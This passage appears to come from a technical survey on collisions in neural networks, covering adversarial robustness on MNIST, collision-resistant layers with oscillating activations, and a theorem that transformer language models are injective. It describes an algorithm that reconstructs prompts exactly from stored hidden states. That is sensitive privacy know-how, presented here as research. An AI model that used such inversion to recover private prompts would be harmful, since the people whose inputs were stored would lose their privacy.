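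Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because standard datasets contain clues that are too robust. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, although people don't recognise an 8 that way. Training on shifted and rotated digits makes such clues less reliable. This training brought the networks' labels closer to human labels, but the networks trained with large ε still did worse than the ordinary network.

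This trade-off concerns nearby images that share a predicted class. Two other results concern images at any distance that share a whole set of activations or logits, so they don't contradict it. A network's features can respond to the change from a 3 to a 5 even if its predicted class doesn't change. Feather and colleagues later found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, and Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was hard to find images of different classes with similar logits in robust models. The human study covers only MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because no other vision dataset then had strongly robust models.

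### Making collisions hard to find

Cryptographic hash functions have collisions too, but nobody should be able to find one in a reasonable time. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* and Benedetti and colleagues' 2026 paper examine whether collisions in a single neural layer can be as hard to find. Their layers have d binary inputs, N binary outputs and random Gaussian weights. If N is less than d, collisions must exist.

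Simple activation functions don't make collisions hard to find. If each unit returns only the sign of its pre-activation, known heuristic methods can find a second preimage (another input with the same signs as a chosen one) for up to about 1.1 outputs per input coordinate. Benedetti and colleagues prove that the algorithm described earlier also finds collisions for any activation that is constant above a threshold κ, if N/d is small enough and κ is at most a constant times √(d/N). The algorithm pushes every pre-activation of both inputs above κ, where the activation returns the same value for both.

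An activation function that oscillates can block this strategy. In the 2026 paper, each unit i has K random thresholds between −κ and κ, where K is odd, and returns

sign(z − tᵢ₁) × sign(z − tᵢ₂) × … × sign(z − tᵢₖ), with k = K.

With thresholds at −1, 0.5 and 2, the output is −1 for pre-activations below −1, +1 between −1 and 0.5, −1 between 0.5 and 2, and +1 above 2. If κ is large enough, the algorithm can't push every pre-activation past these oscillations, and moving a pre-activation steadily in one direction flips the output repeatedly.

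The proof of hardness relies on an overlap gap property. Benedetti and colleagues show that, with high probability, no group of colliding pairs of a certain size has all the similarities between its pairs within a particular middle range. An online algorithm sees the weights one input coordinate at a time and can't revise its choices. If it is run on several layers that share their first columns of weights, it therefore makes the same choices for those coordinates each time. By choosing where the layers begin to differ, the researchers can force the similarities between the resulting pairs into the middle range, which contradicts the overlap gap property if the algorithm reliably finds collisions.

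For large enough κ and K, the chance that an online algorithm finds a collision is therefore at most about 2^(−cN), for some positive constant c. This bound covers only colliding inputs that differ in a large share of their coordinates. The paper handles closer pairs by first passing the input through an error-correcting code, which makes any two inputs differ in many places.

The bound doesn't cover algorithms that can revise their choices. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when N/d is high enough, but leave open whether algebraic, spectral, lattice-based, message-passing or quantum methods could. For a related square-wave activation, the 2025 paper tested two attacks, and both failed before N/d reached the level where its calculations predict an overlap gap. The paper also notes an important exception to the link between such gaps and hardness,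 since linear systems can have widely separated solutions and still be easy to solve by Gaussian elimination.

Linear algebra is also why these results don't protect ReLU classifiers. When inputs are continuous, collisions are easy to find with the null-space vectors and linear programs described in earlier sections. Both papers avoid this by allowing only two values per input. Rounding the colliding inputs to the whole numbers used in an image file usually still leaves a close approximate collision.

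ReLU is also constant below zero. Gaussian weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so reversing the signs in Benedetti and colleagues' algorithm makes it push all pre-activations below zero. It then finds collisions in a random ReLU layer, even with binary inputs, if N/d is small enough. Trained weights aren't random, so neither the algorithm's guarantee nor the hardness bound applies to them directly. Replacing ReLU with a rapidly oscillating function would also make a classifier difficult to train by gradient descent, and neither paper attempts this replacement.

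### Are transformer language models injective?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) claim in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformer language models almost never have collisions. These models read a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token from the final hidden state at the last token. According to their theorem, different prompts give different final states with probability 1.

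The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random initial weights and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also requires every component to be real-analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point), which is true of GELU and tanh but not of ReLU.

The proof uses the squared distance between the final states of two prompts s and s′, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², as a function of the model's weights θ. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate any two prompts, so h isn't zero everywhere, and random weights have zero probability of making it zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that a gradient-descent step can't map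 a set of weights with positive volume to a set with zero volume, so the result still holds after training.

A single unit with weight w and no bias shows why the activation function matters. For the inputs 1 and 2, ReLU gives max(w, 0) and max(2w, 0), which are both zero whenever w is negative, so half of all random weights cause a collision. With GELU, the two outputs are equal only when w is 0 or about −0.51, and a random weight has zero probability of equalling either value.

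The result is compatible with GELU's repeated values because the theorem covers only a finite set of inputs. If the numbers representing each token could vary continuously, collisions could return. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing language models as invertible on restricted inputs but not in the strict sense. It also notes that an arbitrary input generated to match a model's output needn't resemble the original. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

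The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers store a limited number of bits. Suppose the last state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries roughly 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Some of those prompts must share a state, though the counting argument gives no way to find them.

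Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from ordinary text and code, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any of the models, which included GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions.

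These tests support the theorem for ordinary prompts, but they can't exclude rare collisions that a targeted search might find. The 10⁻⁶ threshold is also an absolute distance. Without typical distances at the same layer for comparison, we can't tell whether a distance of 0.001 is a clear separation or a near-collision.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered text from hidden states. Their algorithm tries possible tokens one position at a time and keeps the one whose state matches. Given the states at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. This is strong evidence that stored hidden states can reveal private prompts.

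A model can still predict the same most likely next token for two prompts with different last-token states. If the states are close enough, the difference in logits is too small to change which token ranks first. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible image classifier also preserved information that it didn't use.
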